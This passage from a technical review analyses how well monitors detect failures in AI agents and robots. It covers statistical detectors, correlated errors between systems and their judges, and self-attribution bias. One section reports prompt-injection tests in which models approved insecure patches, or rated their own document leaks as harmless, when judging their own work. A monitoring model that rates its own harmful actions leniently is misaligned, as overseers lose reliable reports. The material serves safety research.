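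The detector predicts the next step from the earlier ones and measures how wrong the prediction was. Since an agent may drift off course slowly, the detector adds up small surprises:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+z_t-\kappa)$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>* is how surprising step *t* is compared with healthy runs, and *κ* is a fixed allowance for ordinary variation. If *κ* is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 1, the total grows by 0.5 per step and exceeds a threshold of 3 at the seventh step. The detector keeps separate totals for text, uncertainty and actions, and raises an alarm when the highest exceeds a threshold set using healthy runs.

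The other approach uses fixed rules in ordinary code. One rule recomputes the agent's reported total from the figures its tools returned. Another checks that the agent made every tool call the task required. Dubey compared the two approaches on the same runs.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on healthy runs | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
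| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures from these runs, which made the test too easy. On 120 new runs, with the rules unchanged, recomputing totals caught 54% of failures. Adding the check on required calls raised this to 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.3%. The rules suit only tasks with an answer that a program can recompute and a known list of necessary steps, so they could not judge, for example, whether an agent had written a fair summary of a legal dispute.

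The statistical detector needs no such list, but it has to be calibrated for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one agent model and used it on another, its AUROC was 0.53 and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.89. On runs from another project, it separated failures from healthy runs fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.75, but it caught only 5% of the failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs.

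Dubey also tested a language-model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on runs with planted faults. It caught 55% of them with a 5% false positive rate. It detected all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had returned corrupted content. The statistical detector caught every case of corrupted content in the same collection. Corrupted text looks unlike anything in a healthy run, whereas recognising that an agent has abandoned its goal requires some understanding of the task.

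### How much does run length explain?

Failed runs often differ from successful ones in ways that a program can measure without reading the text. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (October 2026), Naagarajan and Streif tested several signals on 660 runs of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Only 64 of the runs had succeeded.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
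| Distance of the agent's internal activations from those in successful runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text's embedding from those of successful runs | 0.55 |
| Language-model judge, without examples | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked better than embedding the text or asking a language model to judge the runs. The judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, labelled 99% of runs as failures. Most of these labels were correct because 90% of the runs had failed, but the judge's confidence did not separate failures from successes. The test used only one judge and one prompt, so it is a weaker test of judges than Advani's.

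Run length could also inflate the scores of detectors that keep a running total, like Dubey's, as it could for the robot detector STAC. The fixed rules don't have this problem, since a correct total remains correct however many steps it took. But step count alone is a poor monitor, because the link between length and failure can reverse. In the airline tasks, failed transcripts were longer and length alone scored 0.74, while in the retail tasks they were slightly shorter and it scored 0.46.

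The text-embedding score depended heavily on which model played the customer. It was 0.81 in a smaller set of runs where GPT-4o played the customer, but fell to 0.55 when Naagarajan and Streif replaced GPT-4o with an open model without changing the agent's settings. A text monitor may therefore do well in a simulated test and much worse with real customers.

Similar regularities affect monitors that try to identify the step where a run went wrong. A rule that always chose the last step matched the label 67% to 96% of the time. Most failed agents had given up without making a single fatal mistake, so the labels marked the point where the agent stopped, which is usually near the end. Replaying the runs showed that only 66 of the 596 failures had a step after which the goal was out of reach. On failures of that kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

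Naagarajan and Streif therefore propose reporting a method's gain over the best rule that ignores content:

$$L=\mathrm{Acc}(f)-A_{\mathrm{pos}}$$

Acc(*f*) is the share of runs in which method *f* identifies the right step, and *A*<sub>pos</sub> is the same share for the best rule based on position alone. If always choosing the last step is right 80% of the time, a method that is right 85% of the time gains only five percentage points. None of the tested methods beat the best position rule on runs where the agent gave up, but several published systems clearly beat it on other sets of failures.

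The best detector in the table measures how far the agent's activations at each step lie from the average in successful runs, and it scores the run by the largest distance. Its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.68 after a correction for transcript length, so part of its advantage also came from length. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, its AUROC was 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.72. Like the robot detectors that read hidden states, it needs access to the model's internals.

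## Measuring how often two models miss the same cases

A monitor's most important metric is its miss rate on the cases the monitored system gets wrong. This rate can be much higher than the monitor's overall miss rate if the two models tend to fail on the same cases.

A tester can directly measure how often two models miss the same cases by running both on the same situations and counting the failures that the monitor misses. This requires many trials when failures are rare. If a robot fails in 20 of 1,000 trials and the monitor misses six of those failures, the estimated miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 12% and 54%. Most of the evidence comes from an easier test, in which researchers give many language models the same long list of questions and measure how strongly their errors correlate.

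### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of dangerous cases that the system mishandles and *p*<sub>2</sub> the share that the monitor misses. The joint miss rate, the share on which both fail, is

$$P_{\text{joint}}=p_1p_2+\phi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here φ (phi) is the error correlation, the correlation between the two models' right-or-wrong records. It is 0 when their errors are unrelated. The product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is the overlap expected by chance, and the other term adds any overlap beyond that. If both models have an error rate of 10%, the square root is 0.09. Both models then fail on 1% of cases if φ is 0, and on 4.6% (0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09) if φ is 0.4.

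Dividing the joint miss rate by *p*<sub>1</sub> gives the monitor's miss rate on the system's errors. The table shows both figures for two models that each have a 10% error rate.

| Error correlation (φ) | Cases both models get wrong | Monitor's miss rate on the system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100% |

At a φ of 0.4, a monitor that catches 90% of all dangerous cases catches only 54% of the ones the system misses.

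The same correlation makes the monitor less useful when the system rarely fails. Suppose the system mishandles only 2% of dangerous cases and the monitor still misses 10%. With a φ of 0.4, both fail on about 1.9% of cases, so the monitor misses 94% of the system's failures. The maximum φ here is 0.43, because the two models can fail together on at most 2% of cases, and at that maximum the monitor misses every system failure. A reader therefore needs both error rates to interpret φ, since even a moderate value can mean that the monitor catches almost none of the system's failures.

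### Correcting for accuracy

A simpler way to compare two models is to count how often they are both right or both wrong, but this makes accurate models look alike even when their errors are unrelated. If two models make errors independently, they will match on 82% of cases when each is right 90% of the time (81% both right and 1% both wrong), but on only 50% when each is right half the time.

Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues devised to compare image classifiers with people, removes this effect:

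$$\text{error consistency}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

*c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share of cases on which the models are both right or both wrong, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are their accuracies. A score of 0 means they match as often as independent models would, and 1 means they err on exactly the same cases. In the earlier example with a φ of 0.4, the models are both wrong on 4.6% of cases and both right on 84.6%, so their error consistency is (0.892 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.4. Error consistency always equals φ when the two models have the same error rate.

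Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. This can be misleading, because a monitor that answers the question itself and flags any disagreement would catch such a case. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore proposed CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form but replaces both terms. For questions with *m* options each, they are

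$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o}p_1(o)\,p_2(o),\qquad c^{p}_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

The observed term is the average probability, over *N* questions, that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option *o*. The expected term is calculated from each model's average probability for the correct option, on the assumption that independent models would spread the remaining probability evenly over the wrong options.

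Suppose two fully confident models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly and err on exactly the same questions, so their error consistency is 1. If they give the same wrong answer on only a third of those questions, the observed agreement is 0.733, the expected agreement is 0.413 and CAPA is 0.55. A monitor that flagged every disagreement would catch two-thirds of the errors. But many monitors output only "safe" or "unsafe", so two wrong verdicts on the same case always match.

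### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using two public leaderboards. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Pairs of models agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

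Two models with nothing else in common could agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more convincing than others. But Kim and colleagues found that some pairs agreed far more than others. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about seven percentage points more often than other pairs, and models with the same base architecture about eight points more, after adjustment for the other features. On Helm, the same-company effect was only two points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about five.

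Models from different companies aren't necessarily different, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

To study how this similarity changes with capability, Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Because CAPA corrects for accuracy, the rise does not simply reflect more agreement on right answers.

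More recent models show even stronger correlations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on judging which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs of responses, each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68). Five smaller open models, right 66% of the time, had an average correlation of 0.20. If two frontier judges are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 means that the second would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

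### Nine judges and about two independent votes

Correlated errors also limit what a designer gains by adding more models. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as little as that of the whole panel. If the average correlation φ is 0, nine judges provide nine effective votes, and if φ is 1, they provide one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

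Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified two sets of sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli also tested the judges on two tasks with only two possible answers.

| Task | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
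|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better response | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The panel never meaningfully beat its best member. This comparison slightly favors the best judge, because Kohli used the answer key to identify it, and a designer may not have one. But the panel did much worse than independent judges would have. On the MNLI pairs, Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

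All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. No rule for combining the judges' votes could have corrected those 51. The judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning, as many monitors do, slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456, and slightly lowered the panel's accuracy, to 69.2%.

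Numerical estimates show a similar loss. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models made rough estimates of unknown quantities, and their errors correlated at 0.59. At that level, 30 estimates provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

### A forecasting result that is hard to interpret

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the highest error correlations between models from different companies. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like one forecaster with some added noise.

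These figures are not comparable with the others, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For any question, the same outcome enters both models' errors, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.09, so the errors correlate at

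$$r=\frac{0.25}{0.25+0.09}\approx 0.74$$

This is as high as the lowest correlation that Spiro found. The models were not guessing at random, so the example doesn't show how much of their correlation comes from the shared outcome, but it could be a large part. All three models also overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared mistake.

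### Possible causes other than shared data

Companies train their models on much of the same public web text, so shared training data is an obvious explanation for shared errors. Spiro lists it as a possible cause, along with similar training on human feedback and similar architecture, but the study cannot separate the three. The study did find that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's launch varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors do, which suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing. But this comparison used only five topics and narrowly missed statistical significance.

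If each company's own data caused most errors, models from the same company should share many more of them than models from different companies. In most of these studies, the difference is small. Kohli found that same-family pairs were only 0.047 more correlated than others, and that the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues measured 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 among frontier judges from different providers. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Google's Gemma shared more errors with a large version of Alibaba's Qwen than two sizes of Qwen shared with each other. The main causes therefore seem to be common to models from different companies. Shared web text, hard questions or mistakes in the answer key would each explain this.

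Differences in difficulty between cases can produce a high correlation on their own. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and each model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 10% are hard and each model gets 82% of those wrong. Each model is then wrong on 10% of all cases. Even if their errors are unrelated within each group, both models will be wrong on 6.8% of all cases, and φ will be 0.64. The cause of the correlation does not change how many failures the monitor misses, but it does affect the remedy. A monitor trained on different data might recognise an object that the system has never encountered, but it could not interpret an image too dark for any model.

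Wrong labels raise φ more when the models are more accurate. Suppose 5% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong and two models' real errors are unrelated. If each model is actually right 70% of the time, the faulty key produces a φ of 0.03. If each is right 95% of the time, φ is 0.45, because half of their recorded errors are correct answers that disagree with the key. Errors could therefore appear more alike as models improve, even if the models shared no weakness.

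*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found wrong labels in MMLU-Pro, one of Goel and colleagues' two sources, that had carried over into later benchmarks. Wrong labels probably explain little of Goel and colleagues' trend, since two of the models they cite scored only 41% and 51% on questions from MMLU-Pro. They could explain more of the correlation among Hossain and colleagues' frontier judges, which were tested on RewardBench 2. Language models supplied some of that benchmark's labels, which is why Kohli avoided it.

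### What the controlled comparisons found

Several of these studies tested one or more of the other explanations. The table gives error correlations, except in the rows for Goel and colleagues, which give CAPA.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that divided people about equally | 0.39 originally, 0.06 after shuffling |
| Difficulty | Hossain and colleagues adjusted frontier judges' errors for how well open models did on each item | 0.465 before, 0.467 after |
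| Wrong labels | Kohli kept only items on which at least 80% of people agreed | 0.39 on all items, about 0.30 on these |
| Wrong labels | Hossain and colleagues reversed 1% to 10% of the labels for open judges | 0.206 before, 0.208 to 0.226 after |
| Post-training | Hossain and colleagues trained three open models further with reinforcement learning | 0.174 before, 0.153 after |
| Post-training | Goel and colleagues compared Falcon3 with Llama and Mistral, with and without instruction tuning | 0.04 and 0.02 without, 0.17 and 0.16 with |
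| Architecture | Goel and colleagues replaced the instruction-tuned Falcon3 with a version that uses a different architecture, Mamba | 0.17 and 0.16 originally, 0.07 and 0.06 with Mamba |

Both difficulty tests suggest that hard items explain little of the correlation, but they measure difficulty by which items people disagree on or weaker models get wrong. Frontier judges may find quite different items hard. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier and open judges correlated at only 0.07, so the open models' results poorly predicted which items the frontier models would find hard. Goel and colleagues instead grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was almost constant across the groups and rose slightly for the hardest questions.

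In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) took a stricter approach with 24 models and 500 multiple-choice questions. He fitted a statistical model that gave each language model one level of skill and each question its own difficulty, then looked for groups of questions that models got right or wrong together more often than the statistical model predicted. The clearest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B, for example, answered "A" 81% of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letter, not the question. When he counted only questions a model answered correctly in every position, little remained, and most of that depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

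This is evidence against large groups of models having gaps in knowledge specific to each group, but it doesn't rule out a gap that all the models share. If every model's training data lacked a topic, questions on it would be hard for every model, and Ali's method would count this as difficulty. Correcting for difficulty can therefore remove part of the effect of shared data. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) illustrates the problem with image classifiers. Most photographs in ImageNet were either easy for all the networks tested or too hard for all of them, whatever their architecture. Some of the hard photographs may be impossible to classify from the pixels, while others may be impossible only for a network trained on ImageNet.

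The tests of wrong labels are also incomplete. Kohli's result suggests that most of the correlation remains on items with a clear answer. Hossain and colleagues reversed labels only for open judges that were right about 63% of the time, and a few wrong labels should matter little for such judges. They reported no such test for the frontier judges, where wrong labels could matter much more.

Results conflict on how post-training affects the similarity between models. Hossain and colleagues' extra training slightly reduced the correlation, but they trained for only 100 steps. Instruction tuning is far more extensive, and Goel and colleagues suggest that similar tuning datasets may explain why tuned models resemble each other more. Their architecture test included too few models to show whether architecture or training matters more. Before tuning, the two Falcon3 models were more similar to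 each other than to Llama or Mistral, despite their different architectures. After tuning, the standard Falcon3 resembled Llama and Mistral more than it resembled its Mamba counterpart.

### Changing the training data

The most direct test would change only the training data. Researchers have come closer to this with image classifiers than with language models. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a version with altered textures. Across five test sets, their error consistency ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. Two different architectures, both trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, had higher error consistency on every set, from 0.56 to 0.74. Both pairs were tested on the same images and labels, so a difficult or badly labelled test cannot easily explain the difference.

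In *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021), Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared a standard ResNet-50 with many other networks, most of them about equally accurate. Some differed from it only in their random starting values, others in their settings, architecture, training objective or dataset. The errors overlapped less as these differences grew, and least when the networks were trained on different datasets. Averaging the predictions of ResNet-50 (76.5% accurate) and ALIGN (75.5%), a model trained on a much larger collection of images and captions, raised accuracy to 83.4%.

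The models also made different kinds of errors. CLIP, which AESOP used to recognise familiar scenes, did better on human-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues suspect that the datasets explain this difference. But CLIP and ALIGN were also trained on a different objective, matching images to captions, and the pairs of models whose errors overlapped least usually differed in both data and objective.

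These pairs resemble a narrowly trained perception system and a foundation model that monitors it. The results suggest that such a monitor would repeat fewer of the system's errors than another network trained on the same images would. However, the test photographs were ordinary, so the results may not hold for unusual hazards.

For language models, the evidence is less direct. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared models' errors in labelling political and social texts. Of the texts that at least one of two large generative models mislabelled, both mislabelled 52% on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. The generative models' overlap with RoBERTa, which was trained on labelled examples from the task, was only 24%. But RoBERTa is also smaller and has a different architecture, and its training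 examples would have taught it how the human labellers distinguished between categories.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much the text of one helped a compression program shorten the text of another. Pairs whose writing shared fewer patterns also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, even after the study adjusted for capability and the meaning of the text. The relationship was weak but consistent, with a rank correlation of −0.22. Every pair answered the same questions, so a few hard or badly labelled ones are unlikely to explain it. Shared writing habits could come from pretraining, later tuning or both.

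*DataDecide* (2025) describes language models of 14 sizes, with each size trained separately on 25 collections of text to find out which data work best. Researchers could use these models for a cleaner test by keeping the size and training method fixed and checking whether models trained on different collections share fewer errors than models trained on the same one. The largest has only 1 billion parameters, so the answer might not hold for frontier models. The existing image studies support the claim that shared training data makes errors more alike, but the language-model studies mostly compare finished products in which data, size and tuning all vary together.

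### From shared questions to monitored systems

Almost all of these tests give two models the same question and mark their answers in the same way. But a robot chooses movements while its monitor judges them, so a weak grip could ruin the robot's attempt without showing whether the monitor would notice. A correlation of 0.4 or 0.56 between language-model judges is therefore not an estimate of the correlation between a robot arm's failures and those of the VLM watching it. It is more relevant to a language model that reviews another language model's answers or tool calls.

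Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, came closer to measuring what a monitor adds. They had 37 models solve problems and check each other's solutions, and recorded how often a checker accepted a wrong one, which is the monitor's miss rate on the monitored system's errors. Checking helped less when the two models tended to produce similar solutions, as related models often do. The problems were mostly maths, logic and exam questions with known answers, so the study measured this miss rate on familiar kinds of task.

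A checker may also accept wrong answers because it is lenient in general, not because it shares the solver's mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these causes in a study of medical images by using only answers known to be wrong and adjusting for each checker's leniency and for how convincing each model's errors are. A similar test for robots would use only failed attempts and include several monitors and robot policies.

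We can already read some of the robot and driving results this way. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model caught 31 of the 35 misleading signs and lights for which the simulated car stopped unsafely. But the car followed hand-written rules, so the test provides little evidence of whether two models that learned from the same data would miss the same cases. Their block-sorting test used a learned policy, but the language model flagged successes about as often as failures, which suggests that it lacked information about the arm more than that the two models shared a blind spot.

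New situations could change both the error rates and the correlation. If an unfamiliar hazard raises both models' error rates from 10% to 50% while φ stays at 0.4, the joint miss rate rises from 4.6% to 35%, and the monitor misses 70% of the cases the system gets wrong, up from 46%. φ might rise too if the hazard was missing from both models' training data.

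## When the monitor judges itself or a close relative

The easiest monitor to set up for a language model is often the model itself. For example, a coding agent may review its own patch before anyone merges it, or an assistant may decide whether its next action is safe. The monitor and the monitored system then share all their training. Other pairs share only part of it, such as two models from one family, or a robot policy and a VLM with the same image encoder (the component that turns an image into embeddings).

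A closely related monitor may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognise it, or it may be able to recognise the error but rate it leniently because the work is its own. Showing the model the same work in a new conversation helps to tell these apart, because if the model flags the error there, it did not lack the knowledge.

### Rating an action it has just taken

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues made this comparison in *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026) with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one test, the models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct each patch was. The software's own test suite showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to do something insecure (prompt injection). The model then rated the risk of its patch or decided whether to approve it. They also tested an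 email assistant that could leak confidential documents, and 200 written computer-use scenarios, half of them about phishing or scam emails.

In the baseline, the model rated the action from a user message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, it rated the action in the same response that contained it or in its next turn. The table shows the AUROC for telling working patches from faulty ones.

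| When the model rated the patch | Its own patches | Another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| In a new conversation | 0.99 | Not given |
| In its next turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| In the same response | 0.89 | 0.99 |

At an AUROC of 0.99, a faulty patch gets a better rating than a working one in about 1 of 100 random pairs, and at 0.89 in about 11. The errors increased because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. If all ratings had risen equally, their order would have stayed the same, and a designer could have fixed the problem by moving the threshold.

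The other tests showed the same leniency. In one, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that followed an injected instruction when the patch appeared as its own earlier work. In the email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had itself leaked the document. Swings in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the leniency.

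Missing knowledge can't explain these results, since the same model rated the same action differently. But language-model judges scored far below 0.99 in the agent tests described earlier, so these patches were probably easy to judge. On harder work, a model might miss many of its own errors even in a new conversation.

### Why tests on other models' actions look too good

The effect depends on where the action appears and which model produced it. When Khullar and colleagues kept the action in a new conversation but stated that the monitor had written it, average ratings usually changed by no more than half a point out of ten. When they placed another model's patch in the assistant's turn, as if the monitor had written it, the inflation often disappeared. Ratings shifted most when the action was in the assistant's turn and the monitor had actually generated it.

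The researchers suggest that generating an action works like a commitment that biases later judgement, and that models recognise their own output, but they leave the mechanism to future work. The bias may be partly because language models tend to continue a conversation consistently, and an assistant that has just submitted a patch usually defends it. But that should apply equally to another model's patch in the same position, so something about the model's own output must matter too. Position alone can still have some effect, since ratings in the computer-use scenarios shifted even though none of the models had generated the actions.

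This can mislead developers, who often test a monitor on a fixed collection of actions by people or other models. Suppose a developer finds that other models' faulty patches rarely score above 6 out of 10, and sets the system to approve anything rated 7 or higher. In use, the model rates its own faulty patches, and more of them reach 7. The test would have shown the near-perfect separation in the right-hand column of the table, but the monitor would perform as in the middle column.

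The size of this gap is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's text describes Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in both columns, but the figure it cites compares GPT-5 rating its own patches with Claude rating GPT-5's. If the figure is right, some of the difference comes from using two monitors. The comparison within the middle column does not have this problem, and across pairs of models the shift was generally largest when a model rated its own work. The tasks were also short, so how large the effect would be in an agent run with hundreds of steps is unknown.

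### When the prompt names the author

A label that names the author can matter more than Khullar and colleagues' results suggest. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rate sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Each set contained 20 items that one of the models had picked from the same list of 200, so writing style could not give away the author. Sets labelled as the judge's own selection scored 0.43 points higher on average than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had picked them.

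The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and half a point out of ten is 5%. Khullar and colleagues treat a shift of that size as minor because the action's position in the conversation had a much larger effect.

Labeling a text as the model's own work can also change its verdict. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often, on average, when the prompt described a counterargument as their own earlier work. But the direction of the effect can vary. When Chae and colleagues repeated their test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores slightly and lowered scores for feasibility.

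### Favouritism or a shared weakness?

Judges often choose their own answers over better ones, even when the author isn't named. This could be favouritism, or it could be that a model is likely to judge badly on questions it answered badly, whoever wrote the answers. To separate these explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge chose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly bad one from a third model and measured the probability that the judge chose that. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

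| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference when a third model wrote the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 23 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62% | 19 points lower |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 36% | Almost none |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maths | 31% | 5 points higher |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 18 points higher |

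Across 37,448 comparisons, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared, so most of it came from the judges' difficulty with the questions. About a third remained for the larger judges in the table, which a designer would be more likely to use, although each of those rows covers fewer than 60 questions.

Removing favouritism would still leave most of a monitor's misses. On the general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B chose a third model's worse answer about 43% of the time even when it had no answer of its own to favour.

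Chae and colleagues' results without labels fit this explanation. A set of story ingredients can't be wrong in the way a maths answer can, so the judges had no mistakes to share. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. But the preference was only 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that scored nearly everything alike. The judges may also have had trouble recognising their own sets.

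### Judges that resemble the models they judge

Using a different model as the judge avoids self-preference but not shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate CAPA, their measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. The judges marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without an answer key.

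Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. Adjusting for each model's accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, with generally lower values for the largest judges.

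In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. If each model was as accurate in its own words as on multiple choice, the judge accepted at least 30 of every 59 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a miss rate of about 51%, and at least 16 of every 49 from Llama, or about 33%.

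Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. But it could arise even if the judge isn't lenient. Suppose a judge accepts every answer that matches its own, and is right on 60 of 100 questions. Two models each get 50 questions right, all among those 60. On the 40 questions the judge gets wrong, the first model repeats its mistake 30 times and the second repeats it 10 times. The judge gives the first model 80% and the second 60%, although they are equally accurate. Starting a new conversation would not help, because the judge still wouldn't know the right answers.

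### Mistakes passed on through labels

A monitor can also come to resemble another model by training on its labels. Developers often have a model label the training examples because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. The monitor is likely to learn any consistent mistake in those labels, such as always marking a false report of success as safe, whereas random mistakes give it no pattern to learn.

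The closest evidence comes from another experiment, in which Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed more from the smaller models' mistakes. This suggests that labels from a similar model add less new knowledge. However, the researchers did not track which wrong labels the larger models repeated. Models trained this way can outperform the model that supplied the labels, so they don't copy every mistake.

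A test will hide inherited mistakes if its labels come from the same source as the training labels, as they did in the SAVANT driving tests.

### Shared image encoders

Many open VLMs use CLIP's image encoder. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested whether they also inherit its blind spots. The researchers searched large image collections for pairs that CLIP represented almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, placed far apart (below 0.6). They then wrote simple questions about the visible differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

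The test contained 150 pairs of images and 300 questions. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model that can't tell the two images apart can do worse than guessing because it gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

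The researchers also sorted the questions into nine types, such as counting, orientation and viewpoint. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two VLMs built on CLIP, tended to do badly on the same types as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. With only nine types, though, an observed correlation of 0.7 is consistent with a true value from about 0.07 to 0.93.

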